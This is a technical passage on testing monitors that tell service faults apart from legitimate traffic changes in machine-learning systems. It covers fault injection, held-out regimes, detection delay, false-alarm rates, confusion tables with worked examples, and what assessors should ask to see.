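Each type of event should occur at several sizes and at durations on both sides of the boundary. Otherwise a monitor could score perfectly by measuring duration alone. Three sizes, four durations and ten start times make 120 runs for each type of event.

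The operator can avoid most of that computation by recording two runs of the same traffic, one normal and one with the fault always on. The tester can then create a 20-minute fault by switching from the clean recording to the faulty one and back. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can be created by taking a random 0.8% from the faulty recording and the rest from the clean one. This shortcut doesn't work when a fault changes later messages in a conversation or depends on how busy the servers are. No replay can reproduce users' reactions, such as sending a question again after a bad answer.

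To test how the monitor responds to a new regime, such as Japanese requests, the tester should remove every Japanese request from both the reference and the data used to choose settings, then introduce them to simulate a launch. Holding out a random tenth of all requests would leave Japanese requests in the reference, so the test wouldn't show how the monitor responds to a new language. Repeating the test with other regimes shows how much the result depends on the one held out. Similarly, if the operator chose the settings using bit flips, the test should include other types of faults, such as a routing error.

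Before the scored runs, the operator freezes the control limits, the number of components, the boundary, the waiting period and the rules for classifying events. Anyone who helps classify events should see only the evidence they would have in deployment, and someone else should hold the labels. If the operator changes any setting after seeing the results, the test requires a new set of events.

### Delay, false alarms and assigned kinds

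Detection delay is the time from the start of an event to the first alarm. Averaging it over only the detected events can make a monitor look better for missing the difficult ones. Suppose one monitor detects five of ten events, each after 2 minutes, and misses the rest. Another detects the same five just as quickly and the other five after an hour. The second monitor is better, but its average delay is 31 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the first. The tester should report how many events the monitor detected within fixed times, such as 5 minutes, an hour and a day. For short faults, the tester should also report how many the monitor detected before they ended.

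The time the monitor takes to classify a change as a fault or a new regime needs to be reported separately from the time it takes to raise an alarm. A large fault may raise an alarm within a minute, but the evidence that it is a fault may take days to collect.

To measure false alarms per day, the tester counts alarms on traffic with no injected event and no known change. If staff receive a single message for a burst of alarms, the burst should count once. If there are no false alarms in seven days, the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 a day, or three a week, at 95% confidence. Traffic does change at the start of the launch in Japan, so an alarm then isn't false, and the tester should judge the monitor on whether it classifies the change correctly.

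A table comparing each event's true kind with the kind the monitor assigned shows which mistakes the monitor makes. It needs a column for "undetermined", because forcing an answer would hide cases where the evidence was insufficient. Events that raised no alarm should have their own column or a note, since a missed fault is different from one that somebody is still investigating.

### Thirty invented events

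Suppose a test contains 20 short faults, 4 lasting faults and 6 legitimate new regimes, and the monitor detects all of them. A rule that calls every short event a fault and every lasting event legitimate gives this result:

| True kind | Assigned "fault" | Assigned "legitimate" | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fault | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting fault | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| New regime | 0 | 6 | 0 |

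The rule classifies 26 of 30 events correctly (87%), but it misclassifies every lasting fault. Of the ten events it classifies as legitimate, four are faults.

A second monitor also uses fixed prompts, deployment logs and human review:

| True kind | Assigned "fault" | Assigned "legitimate" | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fault | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Lasting fault | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| New regime | 0 | 4 | 2 |

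The second monitor is right on only 24 of the 30 events (80%), but it accepts no faults as legitimate. Most operators would probably prefer it, provided they have people to investigate the six undetermined events. Averaging the success rate over the three kinds of event ranks the monitors more sensibly, with 67% for the duration rule and 76% for the second monitor. Neither figure is enough alone, because a monitor that called every event undetermined would never accept a fault but would be useless.

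The overall score depends strongly on the mix of events in the test. If the test also included ten short legitimate events, such as exam-day surges, the duration rule would misclassify all of them as faults, and its score would fall from 87% to 65%.

Four lasting faults are also too few to show that a monitor classifies them reliably. Even if it classified all four correctly, its true success rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. To support a claim of at least 90%, it would have to classify 29 out of 29 correctly. The 29 faults should all be different, since injecting one routing bug 29 times mainly shows how well the monitor recognizes that bug.

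### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor should first check who labelled each event in the catalogue, and when. A test without lasting faults can't show that the monitor separates faults from new regimes, and one without short legitimate events makes short faults look easier to identify than they are.

The results should include the full table of counts, broken down by the size and duration of each event. A monitor that detects a routing error affecting 16% of requests may miss one affecting 0.8%, and an average over both would hide the difference. The assessor should also check the date the operator froze the settings, and whether any held-out regime, or a close relative of one, appears in the data from before that date.

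The operator needs to compare the monitor with simpler methods by running the duration rule on the same events, and then running the complete monitor with the T² chart switched off. If the fixed prompts, logs and reviewers produce the same table without T², the chart isn't what separates faults from legitimate changes, though it may still help by raising alarms sooner.

Finally, the assessor should ask for evidence from a live service, which is rare for monitors of any kind. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, of which 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and 9 evaluated monitoring in live production. An operator can collect such evidence by letting the monitor classify live events for several months without acting on its classifications,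 then comparing these with the causes that staff later confirm. Those months may include only one or two lasting faults, so the assessor will need the injected events as well.
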